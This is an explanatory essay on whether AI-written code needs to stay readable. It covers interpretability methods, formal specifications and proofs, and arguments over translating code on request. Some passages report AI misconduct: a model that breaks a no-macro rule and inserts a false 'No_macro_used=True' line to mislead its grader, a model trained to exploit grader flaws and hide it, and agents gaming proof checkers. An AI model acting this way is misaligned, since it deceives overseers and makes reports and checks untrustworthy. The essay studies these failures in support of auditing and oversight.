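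Suppose the string is "cat". After writing "c", the program looks for the position after a "c" and finds the "a" there. It then finds the "t" after the "a" in the same way. This would not work for "noon", where one "o" is followed by "o" and the other by "n", but the network only had to copy strings without repeated tokens.

The first of the decompilation's two stages translates the whole network into RASP. The translation is exact if the network's normalisation steps, which rescale its internal numbers, can be replaced with simpler fixed ones without changing the network's answers. But the translation's length grows exponentially with the number of layers. A one-layer network for finding the most frequent character in a string became 56 lines of RASP, and a four-layer network for the same task became 16,201,616 lines.

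The second stage removes every part that makes little difference to the output and replaces learned tables of numbers with standard operations where it can. Both programs shrank to three lines, which count how often each character occurs and choose the highest count.

Shortening the program can change its behaviour, so Huang, Bakalova and colleagues compared it with the original network on random inputs up to 150 tokens long. An input counted as a match only if the program and the network made the same prediction at every position that mattered in training. A decompilation was successful if at least 90% of inputs matched. A program that only just met this threshold would not be a faithful translation, because it would differ from the network on 10% of the inputs, and those might include any rare misbehaviour an auditor is looking for.

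Whether a network could be decompiled depended on how well it had learned its task. The researchers trained each network on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and then tested it on longer ones. On eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, a network kept working on the longer inputs. Decompilation succeeded for all eight of these tasks and failed for the other three. The other tasks were simple formal languages, in which the network has to identify which symbols may come next, for example to keep brackets balanced. Networks for 14 of the 17 languages handled longer inputs, and decompilation succeeded for nine of them.

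Huang, Bakalova and colleagues suggest that a network that fails on longer inputs has learned a collection of shortcuts, for which no short program exists. If they are right, better tools would not help with such networks. A limit of the method may explain the five languages where decompilation failed even though the networks did well on longer inputs.

Even a successfully recovered program is not always fully readable. The program for sorting whole numbers still contains a learned table and a learned function, and the researchers worked out what the function does by trying it on 12 sample inputs.

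All of these networks were tiny, with one, two or four layers, and each had learned a single task. Llama-3B, a small language model by current standards, has 28 layers. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training data is so varied, but that it might contain short programs for particular tasks. Other researchers have found the copying mechanism described above in real language models.

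### Python stand-ins for attention heads

Another approach is to translate a language model one component at a time. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) recorded which tokens each attention head draws on in a set of simple stories. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of these patterns and asked it for Python functions that predict them from the text alone. Generating programs for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

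A program's score is its overlap with the head's real pattern. The overlap is the sum of the smaller of the predicted and actual weights for every pair of tokens, divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a head puts 0.8 of its weight on one token and 0.2 on another, and the program predicts 0.6 and 0.4, the overlap is (0.6 + 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. The best programs averaged 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B.

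A stricter test is to replace the head in the model with the program. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 16% in the best case. When the researchers deliberately used programs of the wrong type, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because some heads do very little. Many of the heads that the programs match best attend mostly to the first token of the text, whatever it is. In TinyLlama, deleting heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs until about a quarter were gone. The programs also describe only which tokens a head attends to. The weights still determine what the head passes on from those tokens, as well as all the calculations between the attention steps.

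### Turning internal activity into text

Some researchers describe what a model is doing at a particular moment instead of trying to recover a program. While a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Anthropic's Claude models to describe activations in words.

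One copy receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. A second copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the first copy when the second comes close. This resembles the test of rebuilding code from its explanation, except that it compares lists of numbers instead of program behaviour. The measure of success is

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activation) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

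If guessing the average gives a squared error of 10 and the rebuilt activation has a squared error of 3, the score is 0.7. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, so a considerable part of each activation was lost in the conversion to text and back.

A high score does not guarantee that the text is true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early experiments the text became garbled while the score went up. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries. They then checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

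They also tested whether the descriptions correspond to something that affects the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This worked only about half the time, but the model's most common final words became "mouse" and "house" instead of "rabbit".

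A safety audit shows what such a tool could add to reading code. Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without using macros, but it used one and put the line `No_macro_used=True` at the top of its script. Descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it. The model's written output contained none of this reasoning. A reviewer could tell from the script that the line was false, but would have to guess whether it was a mistake or deliberate.

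The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check these claims against the text the model had read. Nobody can check claims about the model's reasoning this way, so the researchers used other methods to support their main conclusions.

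It is unclear whether more training helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that unsupported details increased under the same method, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting what a model would do. Chen slowed the growth of false details, while keeping the gain in usefulness, by training the describing model on the whole range of activations that would fit a description. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) also reports a reduction in false claims, partly from using several layers and positions at once. In its auditing tests, every score improved early in training, but some got worse when training went on for long.

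Despite their errors, the descriptions can help an investigator. In one test, researchers had trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents that could talk to the model and read descriptions of its activations identified the cause of this behavior without seeing any training data. The cause appeared only in descriptions of some layers. Descriptions of a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the reason behind them.

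Such a description is an explanation rather than a translation, because it covers one activation at one token, and nobody could run it or use it to predict the model's answer to every new input.

### What the laboratories now aim for

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these work together. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within about six to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but methods that translate its activity into text are improving, and Anthropic already uses them in monitoring. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

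Lindsey says the need for interpretability methods is growing because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved away from ambitious reverse engineering towards solving specific problems.

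Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more optimistic about understanding the networks themselves. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons, or basic units, in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and that only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many researchers had concluded that a typical neuron mixes several unrelated jobs. An automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, with less capable tools and an older model, could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons.

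Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included. Even if the percentages are right, a list of what each neuron responds to is more like a list of variable names than a program. Someone would still have to work out how billions of connections combine the neurons into a procedure, and then make the result short enough to read.

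### Concepts without words

A network might also use concepts that people have no words for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *Position*, argue that people cannot understand AI with their existing vocabulary, because humans and machines divide the world into different concepts. They propose coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise.

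This would be a problem for every method in this section that produces an explanation in ordinary language. A model that has to describe an activation in existing words may choose the nearest familiar concept, and a reader could not tell that the match was poor. The equivalent in a decompiled program is a variable with a plausible but wrong name.

However, some concepts can be explained even though no single word names them. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that at first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later also to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". English has no word for that group, but one sentence can explain it. A new word would be most useful for a concept that comes up so often that repeating its description would make an explanation too long.

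Hewitt and colleagues taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes its answers more varied. These examples show that a new word can help people control a model. Because people already understand length and variety, the examples do not test the harder question of whether people could learn a concept that only a machine had used before.

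## Specifications, tests and proofs in place of reading the code

Some people would let AI systems write programs that nobody can read, as long as someone can check what the programs do. A tester would still have to read the test cases, and someone relying on a proof would have to read the specification that the program was proved to meet. Checking this way saves effort only if the tests or specification are easier to understand than the program, and it is safe only if they cover everything that matters.

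### Tests

A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the answer that the tester expects. Suppose a program has to sort numbers, and the tester writes three cases. The list 3, 1, 2 should become 1, 2, 3, a list with only a 5 should stay the same, and an empty list should stay empty. This Python function passes all three:

```python
def sort(numbers):
    return sorted(set(numbers))
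```

`set` removes repeated numbers, so the function turns 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2. Testers often measure coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Coverage here is 100%, but the tests miss the error because none of the test lists contains a repeated number. Anyone who relies on tests therefore has to read the inputs and expected answers and think about which kinds of input are missing.

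Testing programs more extensively can considerably lower the share that pass. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write ten programs for each of the 164 HumanEval problems. Of these programs, 92.6% passed the original tests, but only 77.4% passed an extended set.

### A sorting specification with a gap

A proof can cover every input, including those that no tester thought of. Dafny, for example, is a programming language with a built-in verifier. It works like this:

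1. Someone writes a specification. Its preconditions limit the inputs, and its postconditions state what must be true of the result.
2. A person or an AI system writes the program, along with hints for the proof, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats.
3. The verifier turns all of this into logical conditions, and a solver tries to prove that every permitted input leads to a result that meets the postconditions.

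If the solver succeeds, a person can skip the program and the hints and read only the specification. Here is one for sorting, with a program that meets it:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition. It requires that no number in the output `b` is larger than a later one. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list, which meets the specification because it has no numbers out of order. The author forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

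Some obvious repairs leave gaps too:

| The output must be in order and... | Input | Wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing else) | 3, 1, 2 | empty list |
| have the same length as the input | 3, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| have the same length and contain only numbers from the input | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| have the same length and contain all the input's numbers and no others | 2, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 |

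The right requirement is that each number occurs equally often in both lists, which Dafny writes as `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`. Together, the two `ensures` lines allow only one output for each input, but they don't limit the program's running time or memory use.

Tests and proofs miss different errors. A single test with the input 3, 1, 2 would have exposed the wrong outputs in the first three rows. Checking the Python function against the complete specification would have shown that it drops repeated numbers.

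### Programs and proofs written by AI

Proofs that a computer can check used to take experts years. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. The proof is in Lean, the programming language and proof checker from the smart contract study.

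Models now apply the same skill to software. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) asked nine models to write programs from formal specifications and prove them correct. At least one of the nine succeeded on each of 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust code) and 27% in Lean. Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code.

By November 2026, the results in Lean were far better. In *Eureka*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe a public service that writes proofs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model that was not specially trained for the task.

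| Collection | What the AI had to write | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlgoVeri | program and proof | 77 of 77 |
| VERINA | proof for a given program | 188 of 189 |
| NTP4VC | proof of a given condition about a program | 585 of 600 |

AlgoVeri tasks cost about nine cents each on average, including failed attempts, and half took less than 50 minutes. On VERINA, OpenAI's older model o3 had proved only 4.9% of the tasks, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

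AI agents have also taken on larger programs. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that they moved a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks.

For some programs, the specification can be an older program. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents write a faster version of an existing program and prove that the two are equivalent. A company could keep a slow, readable sorting function as the reference and run a fast one that people can't read. The auditor then has a faithful readable version as well as a proof, but somebody has to keep the old program up to date.

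### Specifications that are too weak

A specification that requires too much usually causes trouble during the proof. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a faulty Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. Because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and nobody can prove it. Ganguly and colleagues' service similarly proved that the statement of the one VERINA task it didn't solve was false because a precondition was missing.

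A specification that requires too little is easier to meet than the right one, so a successful proof doesn't show that the specification was strong enough. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original task.

Vempaty and colleagues found a much larger gap when they reproduced an earlier method for writing verified programs. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. Dafny still checked other properties, such as whether the programs always finish. The example the method gives the model also has no postcondition, which may be why the model left them out.

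Their own system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests in one collection and 15% in another. Some of these failures may have other causes, such as a wrong test or an error in converting the program from Dafny to Rust.

A tool can prove that a specification is loose. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. To prove weakness, the tool looks for a second program that also meets the specification and an input on which the two programs give different outputs. For the faulty sorting specification, the input 3, 1, 2 and the program that returns an empty list would be enough.

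One of their examples calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. The specification requires only that the answer is not negative, so a program that always returns 0 passes. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462.

To prove that a specification is strong, the tool writes a small program that calls the function twice with the same input. Dafny then has to prove, using only the specification, that the two results are equal, which it can do only if the specification allows just one result for each input.

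Silva and colleagues labelled 3,910 Dafny functions in this way and found that 85% of the specifications were weak. Existing labels were unreliable. In one group of functions, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. People who had labelled another collection of 218 functions by hand had called 19 weak specifications strong.

Weakness by this definition is not always a mistake, since a route planner may reasonably return any of several equally short routes. A strong specification can also be wrong, for example if it sets weekly pay at 21 times the hours worked instead of 12 times.

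Professional projects have had the same problem. IronFleet is a verified system, written in Dafny, that keeps copies of data on several computers. Its program ensured that a request sent twice took effect only once, but its specification didn't require this. Silva and colleagues report that other researchers removed that safeguard with a small change, and the program still passed verification. Without the safeguard, a payment request sent twice could charge a customer twice.

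Someone can also test a specification directly by giving it right and wrong answers to see which it accepts. The faulty sorting specification would accept an empty list as the answer for 3, 1, 2. Vempaty and colleagues tried an automated check of this kind on 1,316 programs that had already passed verification and hidden tests. Only 40.7% had specifications that passed all the checks.

### Proof-carrying code

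Writing a full specification for every program takes a lot of work. George Necula proposed a cheaper arrangement in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), for computers that run programs from authors they have no reason to trust:

1. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only the data it receives.
2. The author sends machine code together with a proof that it follows the policy.
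3. A tool on the owner's computer goes through the code. For each instruction that reads or writes memory, it works out a condition that must be true for the instruction to be safe.
4. A small checker goes through the proof, and the computer runs the program only if the proof establishes every condition.

The assembly function from the section on decompilers, which adds up a list, reads memory in only one instruction. Suppose the list has seven entries of eight bytes each, starting at address 1000, so the last entry starts at 1048. The instruction is safe if it always reads from the start of one of these entries. The author's proof uses a fact that is true at the start of every pass through the loop:

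address = 1000 + 8 × (7 − entries left)

The instruction runs only when one to seven entries are left, so the address is always one of 1000, 1008 and so on up to 1048. Such a fact can be difficult to find but is simple and fast to check.

If an attacker changes the code so that it reads an eighth entry, the condition becomes false and the proof is no longer valid. If the proof is still valid after some other change, the changed program is safe too. The owner doesn't need to know who wrote the program or whether anyone has altered it.

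People only have to read the policy, which can cover thousands of programs, but they learn very little about each one. A version of the function that always returns 0 would still follow the policy. Proof-carrying code is therefore a good replacement for reading the code when people want to know whether a program can do a particular kind of harm, but not when they want to know whether it does its job.

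AI-written proofs use the same division of labour, but the checker must also guard against cheating. Bursuc and colleagues blocked known tricks, such as replacing a postcondition with `true` or adding a line that turns off checking. Ganguly and colleagues' service compares the finished file with the user's original statements before accepting a proof.

### Errors in the checker

Lean relies on a small central program, the kernel, to check every proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The disproof was wrong, but the kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check part of an unusual kind of definition. A second checker called nanoda also accepted the disproof, because the version in use was a week old and had a different bug. Lean's developers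 posted a fix one hour after someone reported the cause.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. An AI system at OpenAI had found other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

A more thorough solution is to prove that the checker itself is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker but not errors in the compiler that builds it, so there is also a Rust version, which uses a different compiler. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a concern that AI agents might exploit a checker's bugs instead of writing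 real proofs. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, has not seen an agent try this without being asked.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest trial of trusting a check without reading the proof came in November 2026, with a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that the hypothesis implies the tightest possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

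On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and no paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

What people had to read was much shorter. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, states the hypothesis like this:

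```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the known exceptions −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is one half. A reader also has to check the definition of `riemannZeta`. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project in which people wrote both the statement and the definition before the proof existed.

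The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully examined the statement.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers, including Lean's kernel and con-leche, accepted the proof. They worked on an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

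In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) also reports the results of his own checks. All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof used no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. They also made a version of about 300,000 lines, meant to be easier to read. Nobody had to compare the short proof with the original, because both prove the same statements. Rubinstein ran six checkers on the short proof, and all of them accepted it after five hours.

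Mathematicians can now rely on the Riemann hypothesis in their own work, but they can't learn from the check which ideas make the proof succeed or whether those ideas would solve other problems. Rubinstein has started a guide for human readers, with help from several AI systems. The draft of November 22 has 265 pages and reduces the proof to 13 hypotheses stated in classical terms, but doesn't yet prove any of them outright. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a reaction that Torres collected, expected distilling the ideas to take years.

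A written explanation also needs its own check. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow and finds that they do not correspond. Checking the Lean version therefore does not show whether the written argument is right.

A check is especially easy to trust for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement takes a few lines, rests on a carefully examined library and will never change. A payroll program might need hundreds of rules, which nobody outside the company has examined and which change when the law does. Some mathematical statements are long too. According to Buzzard, the Lean statement of the theorem classifying finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. He has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked its definitions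 of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

Understanding also matters less for a finished theorem than for a program that people keep changing. If the wage rises to 13 dollars, a proof that the old program was correct won't help anyone find which 12 to replace. An AI system could instead write a new program and proof from a revised specification, and then people would need to understand only the specification.

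### Requirements that resist a formal specification

Some requirements are too vague for anyone to prove that a program meets them. *Abductive Vibe Coding* (Murphy, Babikian and Chechik, January 2026) proposes a method for such cases. "Vibe coding" means having an AI system write a program from an ordinary description, and "abductive" refers to reasoning by forming hypotheses. The AI system proposes conditions that, if they are all true, would make its program adequate.

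In their example, a financial firm wants a program that looks for signs of money laundering. The program adds 6 points if an account has transactions with high-risk countries and 3 points if the account is less than 90 days old. It sends accounts with at least 4 points to a person for review and flags those with at least 8, so an account with both signs gets 9 points and a flag. The firm also wants the scoring to follow good practice, and the program's stated reasons must not accuse customers or speculate about them.

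The AI system breaks the claim that the program is adequate into smaller claims until each one is specific enough to check. Software then tests whether the smaller claims imply the larger ones, and checks the claims that concern only the code. The rest go on a list for the user.

| Claim | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| The decision is always "flag", "ok" or "review" | software |
| The program can give only seven different reasons | software |
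| None of the seven reasons is accusatory or speculative | the user |
| The points for each sign follow good practice | the user |

The method works best on the claim about the seven reasons. The user can read seven sentences, such as "Prior monitoring alerts exist for this account", instead of the code.

Other steps are easier to get wrong. In the example, the firm asked for a whole-number score, but the formal version of the requirement allows any real number, and the program can return decimals. The software would still confirm that the program meets the formal version. Murphy and colleagues leave it to the user to check that the formal version matches the original request, but a busy user might miss one changed word.

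The method is still in development, and Murphy and colleagues have not yet tested it with users. Some items on the list may be as hard to judge as the original requirement. For example, the user has to know about money laundering to decide whether 6 points is appropriate for a high-risk country, and could not settle that by reading the code either.

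## Arguments for and against requiring translation on request

Some people think a rule requiring translation on request is unnecessary because tests, AI tools or explanations can replace reading the code. Others think it is too weak because people should always work from code they can read.

### Programs as objects to test

Nir Shavit, who teaches computer science at MIT, argues against readable code in his essay *Farewell to human readable code* (2026), which the university's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, republished in October. He thinks AI systems write readable code today only because they learned from code that people wrote. Chess and Go programs also began by imitating people, but once they trained by playing against themselves, they found moves that even grandmasters struggle to explain. Shavit expects models that learn to optimise code to abandon clear names and tidy structure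 in the same way.

Shavit calls the resulting programs "algorithmic objects". People could test how they behave, much as physicists test nature, and could look inside at great expense, though they might not learn much. AI tools that people trust would establish whether a program is correct, fast and safe. He sees this as close to current practice, in which a manager gives a programmer a task and relies on an estimate of that programmer's skill. He compares it to farmers who balance a pig against rocks and then estimate what a rock weighs.

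His forecast is plausible for code where speed matters most, such as the assembly that SuperCoder writes. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn from millions of games without human judgement. A payroll program has no such score, so somebody has to decide what counts as correct, and that changes when the law changes.

Tests also reveal less about programs than about most physical objects. An engineer who sees a beam hold 100 and then 200 kilograms can reasonably assume that it will also hold 150. But a program can behave normally for every customer number except one, and ordinary tests would almost certainly miss the exception. The story of the pig has a similar problem, since the farmers' result is only as accurate as their guess about the rocks. People who can't read a program need some other way to find out how often the AI tools that check it are wrong.

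### Explaining instead of reading

Huntley argues that someone or something must be able to explain software to people, but that they don't need to read it themselves. He says that for forty years engineers designed almost everything in computing for people to read, write or operate. Computers have consoles, for example, because mainframes had human operators. If people no longer do these things, engineers can reconsider the designs. Huntley has experimented with programs that run without a separate operating system, which removes one of the ways attackers break in.

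The best argument for requiring translation on request is that an explanation can suit the person who asks. Code that a Haskell expert can read is unreadable to most other people, including many programmers. A model can explain the same function to an engineer in detail and to a manager in two sentences.

In Huntley's own example, however, the model both explained his sorting function and rewrote it in Python, so the reader could run the Python version and compare it with the original. A rule based on his view would probably have to require a translation as well.

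### Decompiling on demand

The idea closest to translation on request comes from an online workshop in July 2026, where about 70 computing educators discussed how to assess students who use AI. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) reports the discussion without naming the speakers. One educator had told a model that he would never read a particular codebase and that it should organise the code for its own use. The group then speculated that models might eventually produce programs nobody expects to read, and that if something went wrong, a model would decompile the program into whatever language a person wanted.

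With translation on request, code would have to be made readable only when someone needed to read it. An engineer could ask for Python and an auditor for C, and neither would have to accept the language most convenient for the AI system.

The educators discussed requiring translation on request only as speculation. If people wait until something goes wrong to request a translation, it comes too late to prevent the harm, and nobody knows until then whether the translator works. A workable version would require the AI system to save names and reasons as it writes the code, and require someone to test the translator before anyone depends on it.

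Some of the educators thought people should keep understanding code in case AI tools become unavailable. Others expected language models to become more expensive to use, because companies currently subsidise them, and thought people who understand code would then waste fewer tokens. A translator that runs on an ordinary computer without a language model, as Ghidra does, would also provide some protection against both problems.

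### Code that people can always read

The educators' strongest objection was about precision. People write programs in programming languages partly because English is ambiguous. Models have become good at interpreting English requests, but someone who can't read the resulting code can't check whether the model interpreted the request correctly.

Suppose a company asks for a program that pays "12 dollars an hour, or 18 dollars for people who work more than 40 hours". The higher rate could apply to the extra hours only or to all of them:

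| Reading of the request | Code for more than 40 hours | Pay for 41 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 18 dollars for the extra hours | `480 + 18 * (hours - 40)` | 498 dollars |
| 18 dollars for every hour | `18 * hours` | 738 dollars |

Source code can have only one meaning. Loukides (2024), in *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, borrows a phrase from the programmer Kevlin Henney and calls source code a "repository of determinism", a layer that definitively specifies what the computer will do. An English prompt can't specify this definitively.

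A second argument is that people who release code are accountable for it, so a team can safely release only as much as it can understand. threedots.tech's *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it* describes a seemingly simple feature that grew to 50,000 lines of AI-written code. The code appeared to work, but its author did not want to risk an outage by releasing it unread. Good coding practices were always for the people responsible for the code, since compilers never needed tidy code and agents work quickly without it.

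Source code also has uses besides reading. engrlog's *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error* (2026) points out that engineers compare versions line by line, trace crashes to particular lines and compile the same text for different processors. A translator could restore some of these uses, but only if its output is consistent. If it chose new names each time, the translations of two nearly identical programs would differ almost everywhere, and an engineer could not find the change.

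These are good reasons for people to have an exact text they can read. They don't establish that the text must be the one the AI system wrote, since a formal specification or a faithful translation would also be exact. Permanently readable code does have an advantage, because engineers use it every day and no one has to trust a translator. A translator that nobody has used for three years may fail when an auditor needs it.

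One defender of readable code, writing on threedots.tech, makes an exception for code that controls a program's appearance, and often doesn't review it as long as the result looks good and works.

Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, adds that people have wrongly predicted the end of code before. In the 1990s and 2000s, makers of design tools promised that diagrams would replace it. This is a reason to doubt confident predictions of when code will disappear, but those tools could not write whole programs from a request, so their failure is weak evidence of what AI systems will do.

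### Nobody reads compiler output

Most programmers never look at the machine code a compiler produces. O'Reilly's *The Quality of Auto-Generated Code* asks why AI-written code should be different. If people can specify a program precisely enough to be confident that the code is correct and reasonably fast, they may not need to care whether it is readable.

People also distrusted compilers at first. According to engrlog, Grace Hopper had a working compiler in 1952 but later recalled that "nobody would touch it"; people told her computers could only do arithmetic. Loukides says early compilers had many errors, so programmers kept using assembly as a "court of last resort" when a program misbehaved. They stopped doing this as compilers improved.

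The usual reply is that compilers are deterministic, so the same source code, compiler version and settings give the same binary, while a language model may write different programs from the same prompt. Users can reduce this variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to 0. Loukides objects that the code can still change completely when someone edits the prompt or the company updates the model.

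The exact meaning of a compiler's input is a more important difference than determinism, since a model that always gave the same answer could still be wrong every time. The rules of C determine what `hours * 12` must compute, so anyone can show that a compiler has made a mistake. The request for 18 dollars above 40 hours has no such rules, so someone could argue that either program in the table satisfies it.

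People who ignore a compiler's output can still read its input. If an AI system writes machine code from an English request, there may be no exact text for people to read. The comparison with compilers works much better if the input is a formal specification and a checker confirms a proof that the machine code meets it. The model then doesn't need to be deterministic, because nobody relies on it to be right.

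engrlog also objects to the cost of Elon Musk's plan to have AI systems write binaries directly. Compiling a reasonably complex C program costs a fraction of a cent, and compiling the whole Linux kernel costs less than a dollar. Writing a binary with a language model could take millions of tokens, at 25 dollars per million for Claude Opus 4.6. Glauber Costa, the founder of the database company Turso, adds that an AI system that became better at compiling than current compilers would write a new compiler and use that. engrlog's further claim that language models cannot produce correct binaries is out of date, at least for short programs, as SuperCoder's results show.

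### Asking the AI author again

According to Shavit, AI programmers have a clear advantage because people can always bring them back to analyse or change their code, while a human programmer may have left the company or forgotten the details. He therefore sees no need to spend much effort on comments and readability for human maintainers.

The model that wrote the code may not always be available to explain it, since companies retire old models. A newer model may explain the code well, but it has to work out the original reasons from the code and any surviving records, as a human newcomer would.

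A model that explains its own code can also repeat the mistake it made when writing it. Suppose the company wanted to pay 18 dollars for the extra hours only, and the model applied the rate to every hour. If someone asks what the program does, the model may answer that people who work more than 40 hours receive the 18-dollar rate. This is true of the code and sounds like the original request, so it hides the misunderstanding. A translation by someone else would contain the line `return 18 * hours;`, and a payroll clerk who tried it with 41 hours would notice the extra 240 dollars.

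An account of how the code came about may also be false. Akbar and colleagues report that educators worry about this with students, because an AI agent can generate a plausible history of work that never happened. Many instructors collect students' records of their AI use. In one group, every instructor who was asked said they don't base grades on these records, partly because students leave things out.

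People could have the AI system rewrite a program instead of explaining it. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* warns that this replaces code that has been through review, testing and real use, even if an AI system wrote it, with code that is still unproven. Users may also depend on details that no specification mentions, such as the order of the elements in a file.

Asking the AI author first still makes sense, because its answer may come quickly and point to the right part of the program. But an auditor should treat the answer as a lead to check.

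### A right that few people use

A right to a translation may seem pointless if hardly anyone reads readable code. People often approve code without reading it. The threedots.tech post shows a change of almost 1.3 million added lines, titled "stuff", that someone approved with the comment "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

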